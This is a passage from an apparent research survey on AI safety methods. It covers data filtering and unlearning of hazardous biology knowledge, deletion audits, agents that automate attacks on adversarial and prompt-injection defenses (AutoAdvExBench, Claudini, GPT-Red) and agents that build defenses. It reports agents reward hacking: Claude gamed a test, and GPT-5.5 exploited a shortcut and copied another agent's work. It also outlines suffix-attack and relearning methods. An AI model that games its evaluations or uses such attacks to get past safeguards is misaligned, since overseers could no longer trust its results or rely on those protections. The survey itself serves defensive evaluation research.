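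The proof needs strong assumptions because it has to limit the error in the removal procedure's estimate of how the best weights would change without the record. Guo and colleagues did this for linear models whose training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and they added random noise during training to hide the remaining error. A deep network's loss has many low points, so the proof doesn't extend to a whole network. Errors also build up with each removal, and eventually the company has to retrain.

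Unlearning methods for large language models have no such bound. Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of these methods and found that none produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

### Data points and knowledge

Both guarantees compare the result with a retrained model, which may still contain the knowledge to be removed. Suppose a paper describes a way to make a virus more infectious, and a review article and a textbook describe the same technique. A company that deletes the paper and retrains has removed the paper's influence exactly, but the new model can still learn the technique from the other two texts. A relearning attack would then work equally well against the unlearned model and the retrained one, which satisfies the guarantee even if the attack succeeds every time.

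Deleting all three texts may not be enough either. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it was meant to keep. For instance, it might work out a chemical synthesis route from ordinary chemistry. They therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since it involves specific records that a company can identify.

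To keep knowledge out of a model, a developer has to find and leave out every document that conveys it, and perhaps also material from which the model could infer it. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so the search has to be automatic.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on either filtered or unfiltered text. Training used 550 billion tokens per model, including 50 billion in a final stage with a larger share of scientific and instructional text.

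The full filter works in two steps. First, a program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP collection of hazardous biology text. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The team trained it on about 198,000 labeled documents, including hazardous biology, general biology and ordinary text. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

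The "strong" and "weak" versions of the filter both used only the blocklist in the main stage, where it removed 8.42 percent of the documents. In the final stage, the strong version again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36 percent, while the weak version used both the blocklist and the classifier and removed 4.96 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with an unfiltered one and with copies of the unfiltered model protected by Circuit Breaking. Circuit Breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Some copies also had latent adversarial training, which trains the defense to withstand disturbances to the activations. The team left out TAR because its training took a lot of compute and was delicate.

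They also found a flaw in the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so a model can do far better than the 25 percent expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. They also used a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options together and they measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

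On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but showed more knowledge than the models with Circuit Breaking. Filtering did not visibly reduce performance in other subjects.

### Fine-tuning and answers in the prompt

The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology collection for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The team had built the blocklist from the same documents, so the attack supplied much of what the filter was designed to keep out. The filtered models resisted it better than any of the others. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing defenses, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning attacks are hard to compare. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but restored no biology knowledge in the filtered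 models.

One attack on the activations did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It failed on the second test, so the team suspects it taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

Filtering didn't help when the prompt contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

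This matters because an attacker can connect an open-weight model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information that way doesn't need the model to find it. That's fair for single facts, but a capable model could still help the attacker understand the results and combine them into a plan. This test did not measure that kind of help.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology documents in the final training stage. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the tests.

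### What the training record establishes

If the filtering program worked as described, the documents it removed had no influence on the weights. No attack can change that, and anyone with the data, the code and enough computing power can check it by repeating the process.

The record doesn't show that the filter caught everything. A document that describes a dangerous technique but uses fewer than two of the listed terms goes into the training data without further review. If a collection contains 40,000 relevant documents and the filter catches 99 percent of them, the model still trains on 400, and nobody knows how many are enough to teach it the material. O'Brien and colleagues chose a broad filter for this reason, though it also removed harmless science.

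The record also can't show what the model inferred from the remaining text. The models in the study were fairly weak. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test, and did not train them to follow instructions. A more capable model might infer much more from the same harmless biology, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

The evidence about fine-tuning still consists of attacks that failed. O'Brien and colleagues ran four versions of the main attack, two changing all the weights and two using LoRA, and reported the average. All four used the same learning rate, though the defense TAR had failed after changes as small as a new learning-rate schedule or random seed. The team says it tuned its attacks to be as strong as possible but acknowledges that these attacks can't establish the worst case.

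A good explanation for why these attacks failed is that a filtered model has much less knowledge to recover than one unlearned with RMU, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. A successful attack could therefore show that the filter had missed something, or only that the attacker had taught the model well.

An attacker can still teach the model the missing knowledge. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because WMDP was expensive to make and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. But an attacker needs only the documents, not the expert-written test questions, so the cost of WMDP probably overstates what an attacker would spend.

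O'Brien and colleagues ran these tests on their own models and published the models so that others can attack them. The models are also useful for testing unlearning, because a filtered model is close to the control that Deeb and Roger lacked for WMDP.

Filtering has worked less well for behavior than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Pratyush Maini's team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. This may be because a model needs precise information to answer a virology question but can be rude or obey a harmful request without having read any particular document.

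### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering works only before training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection from a model that has already been trained on unfiltered data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

They began with an ideal case, training one small model on English and Korean and a second, which they call the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. This did not remove all of the bilingual model's knowledge of Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned the language much faster. A new model that started from random weights and copied the same oracle learned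 Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

This is strong evidence against judging removal by a model's answers, since only the attack revealed the difference.

In practice, a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized network. The students relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Robustness also depended on the teacher's quality. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had only 62 percent accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8 percent on those it should have lost, and its student was less robust than the others.

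Training a new network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. More damage makes the result more robust but takes longer to repair.

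At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Companies often distill large models into cheaper ones anyway, so their only extra step would be to apply unlearning to the large model first.

Distillation doesn't guarantee that knowledge is removed. The student is trained on the teacher's outputs, so it can learn any knowledge that leaks into them. UNDO also keeps some of the old weights unless $\alpha$ is 1. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO makes unlearning more robust on WMDP too, but the results closest to those of models trained on filtered data come from small models and artificial tasks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this work tested only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500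 steps. Stronger attacks are therefore still needed to determine how well distillation removes dangerous knowledge from a large model.

### Auditing a deletion

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually can't see how it trained its model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way for a company to produce evidence that it carried out the request. The company keeps both the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$. For a question $x$ with an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, it calculates the average gap

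$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The gap is large if the original model assigns the answer a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. An audit compares the gaps for the deleted data with the gaps for data the company retained. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

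Because some unlearning methods score badly, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that pushes the average gap on deleted data to at least 6 and keeps the gap on other data near zero. A gap of 6 means that the original model assigns each token of the answer a probability about 400 times higher, in geometric average. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter model on TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, the full method raised the average audit score on the largest deletion request from 0.944 to 0.997. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured the gap in four ways and reported the best one for each unlearning method.

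A large gap can also reveal whose data the company deleted, since the unlearned model may answer questions about that person strangely. To hide this, the company uses the original model to draft every answer and the unlearned model only to check the drafts. If a draft's gap is too large, the system bans that draft's main words and tries again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the user gets the draft with the smallest gap.

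The data meant to be deleted therefore remains in the model that writes the answers. The system filters that model's output, and the filtered answers can be false. In one example, the original model's answer places a fictitious geologist on the faculty of the University of Karachi, while the filtered answer is that she isn't affiliated with any educational institution. If she were a real person who had asked to be forgotten, the company would be inventing facts about her.

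The audit can show only that two models assign different probabilities to certain text. RMU scored 0.999 on the same deletion request without the additional training, but on WMDP it had left most of the hazardous knowledge recoverable. The additional training also optimizes the audit score directly, so a company can pass without removing anything from the weights. The paper does not test whether further training brings the data back, or whether other documents contain the same facts.

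An outside auditor would need both models and the person's data, and would have to trust that the company was using the models it had handed over. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay secret, because someone with both models could use the differences between them to extract the deleted data. They warn against using the method for open-weight models. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran a particular program, but they cite work showing that someone can forge a model's training history by reordering the data. They also concede that even retraining from scratch can't show an outside observer that data was deleted.

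## AI agents that search for attacks

After getting past thirteen defenses by hand in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they thought a person would always have to fit the attack to the defense. Their argument applies well to a fixed tool such as AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every defense, but less well to a program that can read a defense's code, pick a known technique and try another if the first one fails.

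Their working method was already close to a loop. They read the paper and the code, guessed why the defense might fail, wrote a loss function to exploit the weakness, ran an optimizer on it, and revised the guess. They considered the loss function the key component of any adaptive attack, because even a perfect optimizer fails if it optimizes the wrong thing. Choosing what to optimize is therefore harder to automate than the optimization itself.

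Yao, Bielik and colleagues challenged the claim within about a year in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They observed that adaptive attacks share reusable parts, and they wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. On ten of the 24 defenses they tested, the program found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it was about as strong or slightly stronger. People still supplied the parts, so the program could not produce an attack that needed a part they had not included.

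### A benchmark of 75 defenses

Language-model agents can write such parts themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often these agents can break image defenses without help. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on it, were among the researchers who had earlier called such automation impossible.

The researchers wanted real research code, so they started with almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to a preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o cut them to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then picked 211 by hand that had public code and differed enough from one another. They left out most of the many variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. They couldn't get most of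 the code to run after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The code that did run came from 46 papers and gave them 51 implementations.

The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from a Google course on attacking defenses. These use ideas from real papers, but their code was rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing the two groups shows how much of an agent's difficulty comes from messy code.

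For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended classifier, the limit on pixel changes and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images, which it may make by any method. A program can then confirm that every change is within the limit and count how many images the defense still classifies correctly. Carlini and Tramèr's team chose this task because no judge has to decide what counts as success. They also point out that researchers publish papers on this same task, so an agent that did it well would be doing research rather than a simplified exercise.

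The benchmark counts an attack as successful if accuracy falls below half of what it was on unaltered images. Usually, a defense is considered broken if an attack lowers accuracy below what its developers claimed. If a paper claims 60 percent accuracy under attack and the agent lowers it from 80 to 45 percent, the claim is false but the attack doesn't count. The agent could also succeed against a defense whose developers had claimed only 16 percent, without refuting their claim. Carlini and colleagues add that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a success on the benchmark doesn't establish whether the original defense fails.

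### Results in 2025

In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded against 11 of the 51 real defenses, or 21 percent. It lowered average accuracy across all 51 from about 86 percent to 63.5 percent. General-purpose coding agents built for other benchmarks didn't succeed against any. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75 percent of the teaching examples, compared with 54 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it succeeded against only 13 percent of the real defenses, so testing the two models only on the teaching examples would have given the wrong ranking for real code.

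In the version of their paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the teaching ones. The rise from 21 to 37 percent slightly overstates the progress, because the first figure is for one agent and the second is for several together. The best comparison is with Claude Opus 4, which broke 30 percent alone.

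Nobody appears to have published scores for models released in 2026. The public results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have become much stronger since then, so the 37 percent from mid-2025 is probably a lower bound on what current agents would score. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some of the 51 defenses may really hold, and the benchmark can't distinguish those from defenses that the agents were too weak to break.

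The March version also recorded where the agents got stuck. It divided the attack into four steps: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable so that it yields gradients, take one step along the gradient, and extend this to many steps of PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. The largest loss, 20 defenses, came at the first step, before any attack had begun. No model succeeded against any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. These are ordinary programming failures, and they don't show whether an agent can reason about a defense.

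The later failures are more directly relevant to the 2020 claim. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent could compute and follow a gradient, but this didn't lead to adversarial examples, and the agent never found the right fix. Finding that fix was the main contribution of the human attackers in 2018. Giving the agent the paper that described a successful attack on the same defense didn't help much, which suggests that the agent could not yet use the idea even when shown it.

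Strictly speaking, Tramèr and colleagues were wrong as of early 2025, but they were right about most real defenses. An attack cost between 51 cents and $3.74 per defense, so a developer had little reason not to try one. But an agent's failure to break a defense was very weak evidence that the defense worked.

### The Claudini search

A year later, agents were improving the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published attacks on language models and left it to invent better ones. The setup follows an autoresearch project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, in which an agent repeatedly rewrote a training program to improve its score.

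All the attacks do the same job. They look for a short string of tokens, called a suffix, that makes a model produce a chosen output when someone adds the string to a prompt. If the chosen output consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and the suffix is $x$, the score is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i\mid \text{prompt},\,x,\,t_{<i}\big).$$

A score of 0 means the model is certain to produce the output. A score of 4.97 means the output's tokens have a geometric mean probability of about 0.7 percent, and a score of 1.19 means about 30 percent.

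In each round, the agent reads the earlier methods and their scores, proposes a new method, writes it as a program, runs it and studies the result. It produces an algorithm that anyone can run against a new model or target, rather than suffixes written by hand.

To keep the comparison fair, every method gets the same number of arithmetic operations, so none can win simply by running longer, and the final evaluation uses held-out targets that the agent never sees during the search. For a model with seven billion parameters and a sequence of 25 tokens, $10^{17}$ operations allow roughly 95,000 gradient computations. The researchers also tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods with a standard optimization tool, giving each one 100 trials, so the agent had to beat tuned versions as well as the defaults.

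In the first experiment, the agent searched for attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads a message, reasons about a written policy and classifies the message as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version of the paper, the best new method succeeded on 40 percent of these requests, and the earlier methods succeeded on at most 10 percent. The revised paper, which adds a second run of the search, reports 80 percent for the best new method and 48 percent for the best earlier one. The two versions aren't directly comparable because the earlier methods' figure also rose, but a gap of 32 points on 40 requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

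In the second experiment, the agent developed attack methods by trying to make each of three older models produce ten random tokens. The researchers then ran these methods against a defense the agent had not seen, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The best method transferred to the new model and task, making the model print the word "Hacked" on all 50 new documents, compared with 82 percent for the strongest tuned earlier method.

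Three other agents did the same search on the random targets. GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned earlier method. The table compares the other two with Claude by loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the practice models.

| Agent | Loss on practice targets | Loss on held-out targets | Best success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 100% |
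| GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, with a shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 | below 82% |
| Best tuned earlier method | 1.70 | 2.45 | 82% |

The claim by Panfilov and colleagues that their methods beat all existing ones is true only on average. Across five models, the best two Claude methods had an average loss of 1.85 on held-out targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. On Llama-2-7B, which the agent had practiced on, every Claude method they list did worse than a tuned version of GCG, the standard method from 2023. On Gemma-2-2B, an earlier method with its default settings beat them all. A test of whether a particular model resists attack should therefore include the old methods as well as the new ones.

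The results on the two defenses also cover less than a real attack would need. An attacker who gets past the safeguard model still needs a prompt that makes the main model answer. The Meta-SecAlign attacks worked directly on token numbers, but a person planting instructions in a document can plant only text, and some of the sequences may turn into different tokens when written out. The researchers also ran the 70-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per weight. The 100 percent figure therefore applies to a slightly easier threat model. Even so, Meta-SecAlign is not secure, since the search attack by Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with ordinary text.

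### What the agents contributed

Most of the improvement came from combining published methods. In the first safeguard run, Claude combined one attack's gradient smoothing with another's ranking of candidate tokens, and the resulting method became the basis for everything after it. The tuned combination reached a loss of 1.84, compared with 4.19 for the better of the two original attacks. In the random-target run, Claude tried one combination, abandoned it, and built on another. Claude and Kimi, working separately, eventually arrived at the same algorithm with different settings.

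Most versions only adjusted settings. When that stopped helping, Claude added ways to escape dead ends, such as randomly replacing a few tokens after a period without progress. Panfilov and colleagues consider these mechanisms the main source of really new ideas. They were rare, and at first they didn't help. In the random-target run, the best version with such a mechanism reached a loss of 0.37, when tuned combinations of old methods had already reached 0.12. But the strongest method in the second safeguard run used one, along with a new way of merging several token changes at once. Its escape mechanism adapted a general search technique that is more than twenty years old.

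When the researchers gave the agents only GCG to start from, instead of the full library of earlier attacks, the results fell sharply. This fits other evidence that the agents were good at finding the best combination of existing ideas but much worse at coming up with ideas they hadn't been given. The approach therefore depends on human researchers having already published dozens of attacks, and an agent would have much less to build on against a completely new kind of defense.

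Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the setup may be partly to blame. The agent had to turn every idea into a complete attack before learning anything about it, whereas a person would run small experiments and look at why something failed. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

A lack of originality matters less for breaking defenses than it might seem, because the human attackers of 2020 also relied on well-known techniques. Their contribution was to diagnose each defense and choose an objective to match, and in Claudini people still did this. The researchers decided that the suffix should make the safeguard model skip its reasoning and immediately judge a message harmless, which exploits how this particular defense works. The agent then found a better way to optimize that objective, which was always the easier part of the job to automate.

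Other systems automate more of the search. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts. The agent receives detailed results for each prompt and uses them to form hypotheses about why the score changed. It can therefore choose the strategy as well as tune it, though it relies on a panel of three judge models to determine whether a jailbreak worked. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI specifically to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. They report that it finds more successful attacks than human red-teamers. That would reverse the result of the 2025 contest, in which people outperformed the automated search, but it is OpenAI's claim about its own system.

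### When the agent games the score

An agent that optimizes a score may raise it in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened repeatedly in Claudini. In the first safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and spent the second half of the run gaming the test. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each attempt from the best suffix of the previous one. The loss on the practice request dropped from 1.19 to 0.03, but the new versions did not improve results on the held-out requests.

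Anyone can fake an attack score, even though a successful attack is supposed to be its own proof, because two different claims are involved. The first is that a particular suffix works on a particular request, which anyone can check by running the model. A suffix that an agent found by starting from an old one still counts, provided it obeys the length limit. The second is that a new algorithm is better than existing ones at finding suffixes in general. A good score on one request can't prove this, because the claim also covers requests nobody has tried yet. Reward hacking made the second claim false, but the first usually remained true.

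Held-out targets exposed Claude's tricks, which depended on one request, but not GPT-5.5's. The random-target task allowed a 15-token suffix and required a 10-token output. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search with the answer already in the suffix, since a model will often repeat what it has just read. This works for any random target, including the held-out ones, so the method had the lowest test loss in the comparison and would have topped the leaderboard in a fully automatic loop. It fell behind the older methods only when the researchers ran it against Meta-SecAlign. By then they had recognized the shortcut, told the agent to stop using it, and left that version out of the main results.

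In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same graphics processors, looked up its solutions, and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and rolled it back to a point before this happened. The copying mattered because the experiment was meant to compare what the agents could do separately. It would be harmless if the goal were only to break a defense.

In a milder example from AutoAdvExBench, an agent had to give a defense a usable gradient, and it wrote a custom gradient that added up the input pixels. The code ran as required, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. This did not affect the final check of the images, and the attack failed.

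Scores that depend on a judge are easier to cheat, and an attack scored as successful may not have worked. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, the attacking model cheated by learning to choose repetitive text. *AutoRISE* uses three judges, which should make fewer mistakes than one, but an agent that sees detailed feedback on every attempt has many chances to find an error that all three share. A person still has to read the attacks scored as successful before anyone counts them.

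### Surviving a search as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues propose requiring every new defense to survive this kind of attack search. If a defense can't, they say, its robustness claims "are not credible".

The proposal addresses a real weakness in how researchers test defenses, because an agent, unlike the developers, has no stake in the defense's success. It is also affordable. Panfilov's team used consumer subscriptions costing $20 to $200 and ran each search on five graphics processors, though the final tests needed larger machines. If the search succeeds, the developer gets a working attack that others can rerun, which is much more useful than a reviewer's suspicion that the defense is weak.

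Recent work suggests that many prompt injection defenses would fail against an automated adaptive attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran such an attack on ten defenses. Five had kept the success rate of a standard fixed attack close to zero, but the automated attack got through all of those five except Progent. The developers of the other four would have learned of the weakness before publishing if they had run this kind of search.

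Whether a defense passes an automated attack test depends heavily on how long the search runs. According to VentureBeat, automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. A developer could honestly report any of these figures, and there is no simple way to calculate the later ones from the first. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The real figure is much lower, probably because some of the tasks are far harder to attack than others, and finding out how many requires a longer search.

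In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set three language models to attack three others in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in the first round, but between 7.9 and 16.8 percent of the time over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could see earlier responses and change its approach. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they used three times the budget. A defense that had survived any one attacker would still have been open to attacks that the others found.

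Running a search for longer doesn't help if it never tries the right kind of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a prompt injection evaluation that leaves out a technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it includes. Claudini's agents use gradients to look for suffixes, so they wouldn't discover that a defense fails when someone rephrases the request in plain language. Claude and Kimi converged on the same algorithm, which suggests that running a second agent may add little if it draws on the same library.

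A common minimum bar would also give developers a target. Because Panfilov and colleagues published their attacks, a developer can train a model to resist them and pass, even if the model isn't safe from other attacks. OpenAI's experience suggests that one search may reveal little about another. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and call it the company's most robust model to date against prompt injection. But Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from a different benchmark, on which attackers got through to GPT-5.6's most capable version 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8 percent for its predecessor. The training may well have helped against the attacks it covered, but it made almost no difference on this benchmark.

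Worse, when the search is gradient-based, a defense that masks its gradients may pass because the agent can't get around the masking, as happened in AutoAdvExBench, while a defense without masking fails. The bar would then favor the kind of defense that misled researchers in 2018. The checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 for human attackers would help. For example, a developer could first show that the same agent, with the same budget, breaks an older defense that uses the same kind of masking.

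So the proposal gives good grounds for rejecting a defense but weak grounds for accepting one. Gray Swan's attacks never succeeded in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 when it operated a computer with extended reasoning. That is a good result, but it covers only one attacker and 200 attempts. *AutoDojo* found that the defenses most likely to keep protecting an agent were system-level ones, which restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. A developer can also examine these restrictions directly and work out which harmful actions they block, including ones no attacker has tried.

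## AI agents that build defenses and argue for their safety

An AI agent that builds defenses can work in the same kind of loop as one that searches for attacks, but its score comes from existing attacks or tests. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present an agent that fine-tunes language models to remove safety failures, including a weakness to one kind of jailbreak. They measure how often the resulting models still fail. A lower failure rate can mean a model has become safer or only that it fits the tests better.

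### Fitting known attacks

Suppose a test consists of 200 stored jailbreak prompts, most of which ask the model to play a character. An agent could raise the score by training the model to recognize harmful requests in any form, or by training it to refuse any prompt that mentions a character. Both methods may score the same, but the second is easier to learn. Even without intending to, an agent that tries many methods and keeps whichever scores best will tend to keep ones that happen to suit those 200 prompts.

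Human developers can also overfit a defense to the attacks they test it against. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its own attack model, but the training made almost no difference on someone else's benchmark. Attack agents can also overfit, as Claude did in the Claudini experiments when it tuned its attacks to one practice request. Anyone can expose an overfitted attack by running it on a new target, but exposing an overfitted defense requires finding an attack that the tests left out.

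### How flawed defenses pass

Automation also lets people test many more defenses, which makes errors in the evaluation matter more. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate defenses, of which 5 are sound and 95 have a serious flaw. If the evaluation passes every sound defense but misses the flaw in 10 percent of the others, then on average 5 sound defenses and 9.5 flawed ones pass. About 66 percent of the defenses that pass are therefore flawed.

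If $s$ is the share of candidates that are sound and $m$ is the evaluation's miss rate, the flawed share of those that pass is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,m}{s+(1-s)\,m}.$$

The 5 percent share of sound candidates is hypothetical but plausible, since 30 of the 32 defenses and detectors that researchers retested between 2017 and 2020 failed at least in part. If half the candidates were sound, a miss rate of 10 percent would leave only 9 percent of the accepted defenses flawed.

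Better automated attacks lower the miss rate $m$. At a miss rate of 1 percent, 0.95 flawed defenses pass on average, and the flawed share of passing defenses falls from 66 to about 16 percent. Producing more candidates of the same quality doesn't change this share.

Feedback can raise the share of passing defenses that are flawed. Suppose the agent sees which candidates failed, revises each flawed one without removing the flaw, and submits it up to 20 times in total. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of passing, 18 percent of the flawed defenses eventually pass. About 17 flawed defenses then pass alongside the 5 sound ones, so 78 percent of the passing defenses are flawed, which is worse than with the weaker evaluation and no feedback. Some revisions would remove the flaw, so the outcome depends on whether fixing a flaw is easier for the agent than hiding it.

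The gain can also disappear if the attack agents miss the same flaws. Two agents that each miss 10 percent of flaws together miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, because $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If both run on the same model and miss the same flaws, the miss rate stays at 10 percent and the flawed share stays at 66 percent. A defense agent built on that model may also leave in the flaws that both attackers miss.

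### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

A study from Anthropic's fellowship program, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), shows how far careful testing can limit these problems. In the study, agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including giving in to jailbreaks, obeying injected instructions, deception, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

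For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote it down before seeing any results. It then trained an open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could build on one another's results. A monitoring model rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

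The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 40 percent, while an ordinary average would give 57. A method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark.

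The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, 67 percent for jailbreaks, 79 percent for prompt injection, and 96 percent for reward hacking.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the methods had overfit the benchmarks. They kept one extra benchmark per problem hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and another grades the response. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, agents that optimized only one benchmark produced a method that didn't generalize, which is direct evidence of overfitting and suggests that varied tests reduce it.

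The hidden benchmarks were deliberately similar to the ones the agents had optimized for. For deception, all of them concerned models that lie under pressure, so a method could pass without affecting the separate problem of models that lie because someone tells them to. For power seeking, the hidden test consisted of other games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

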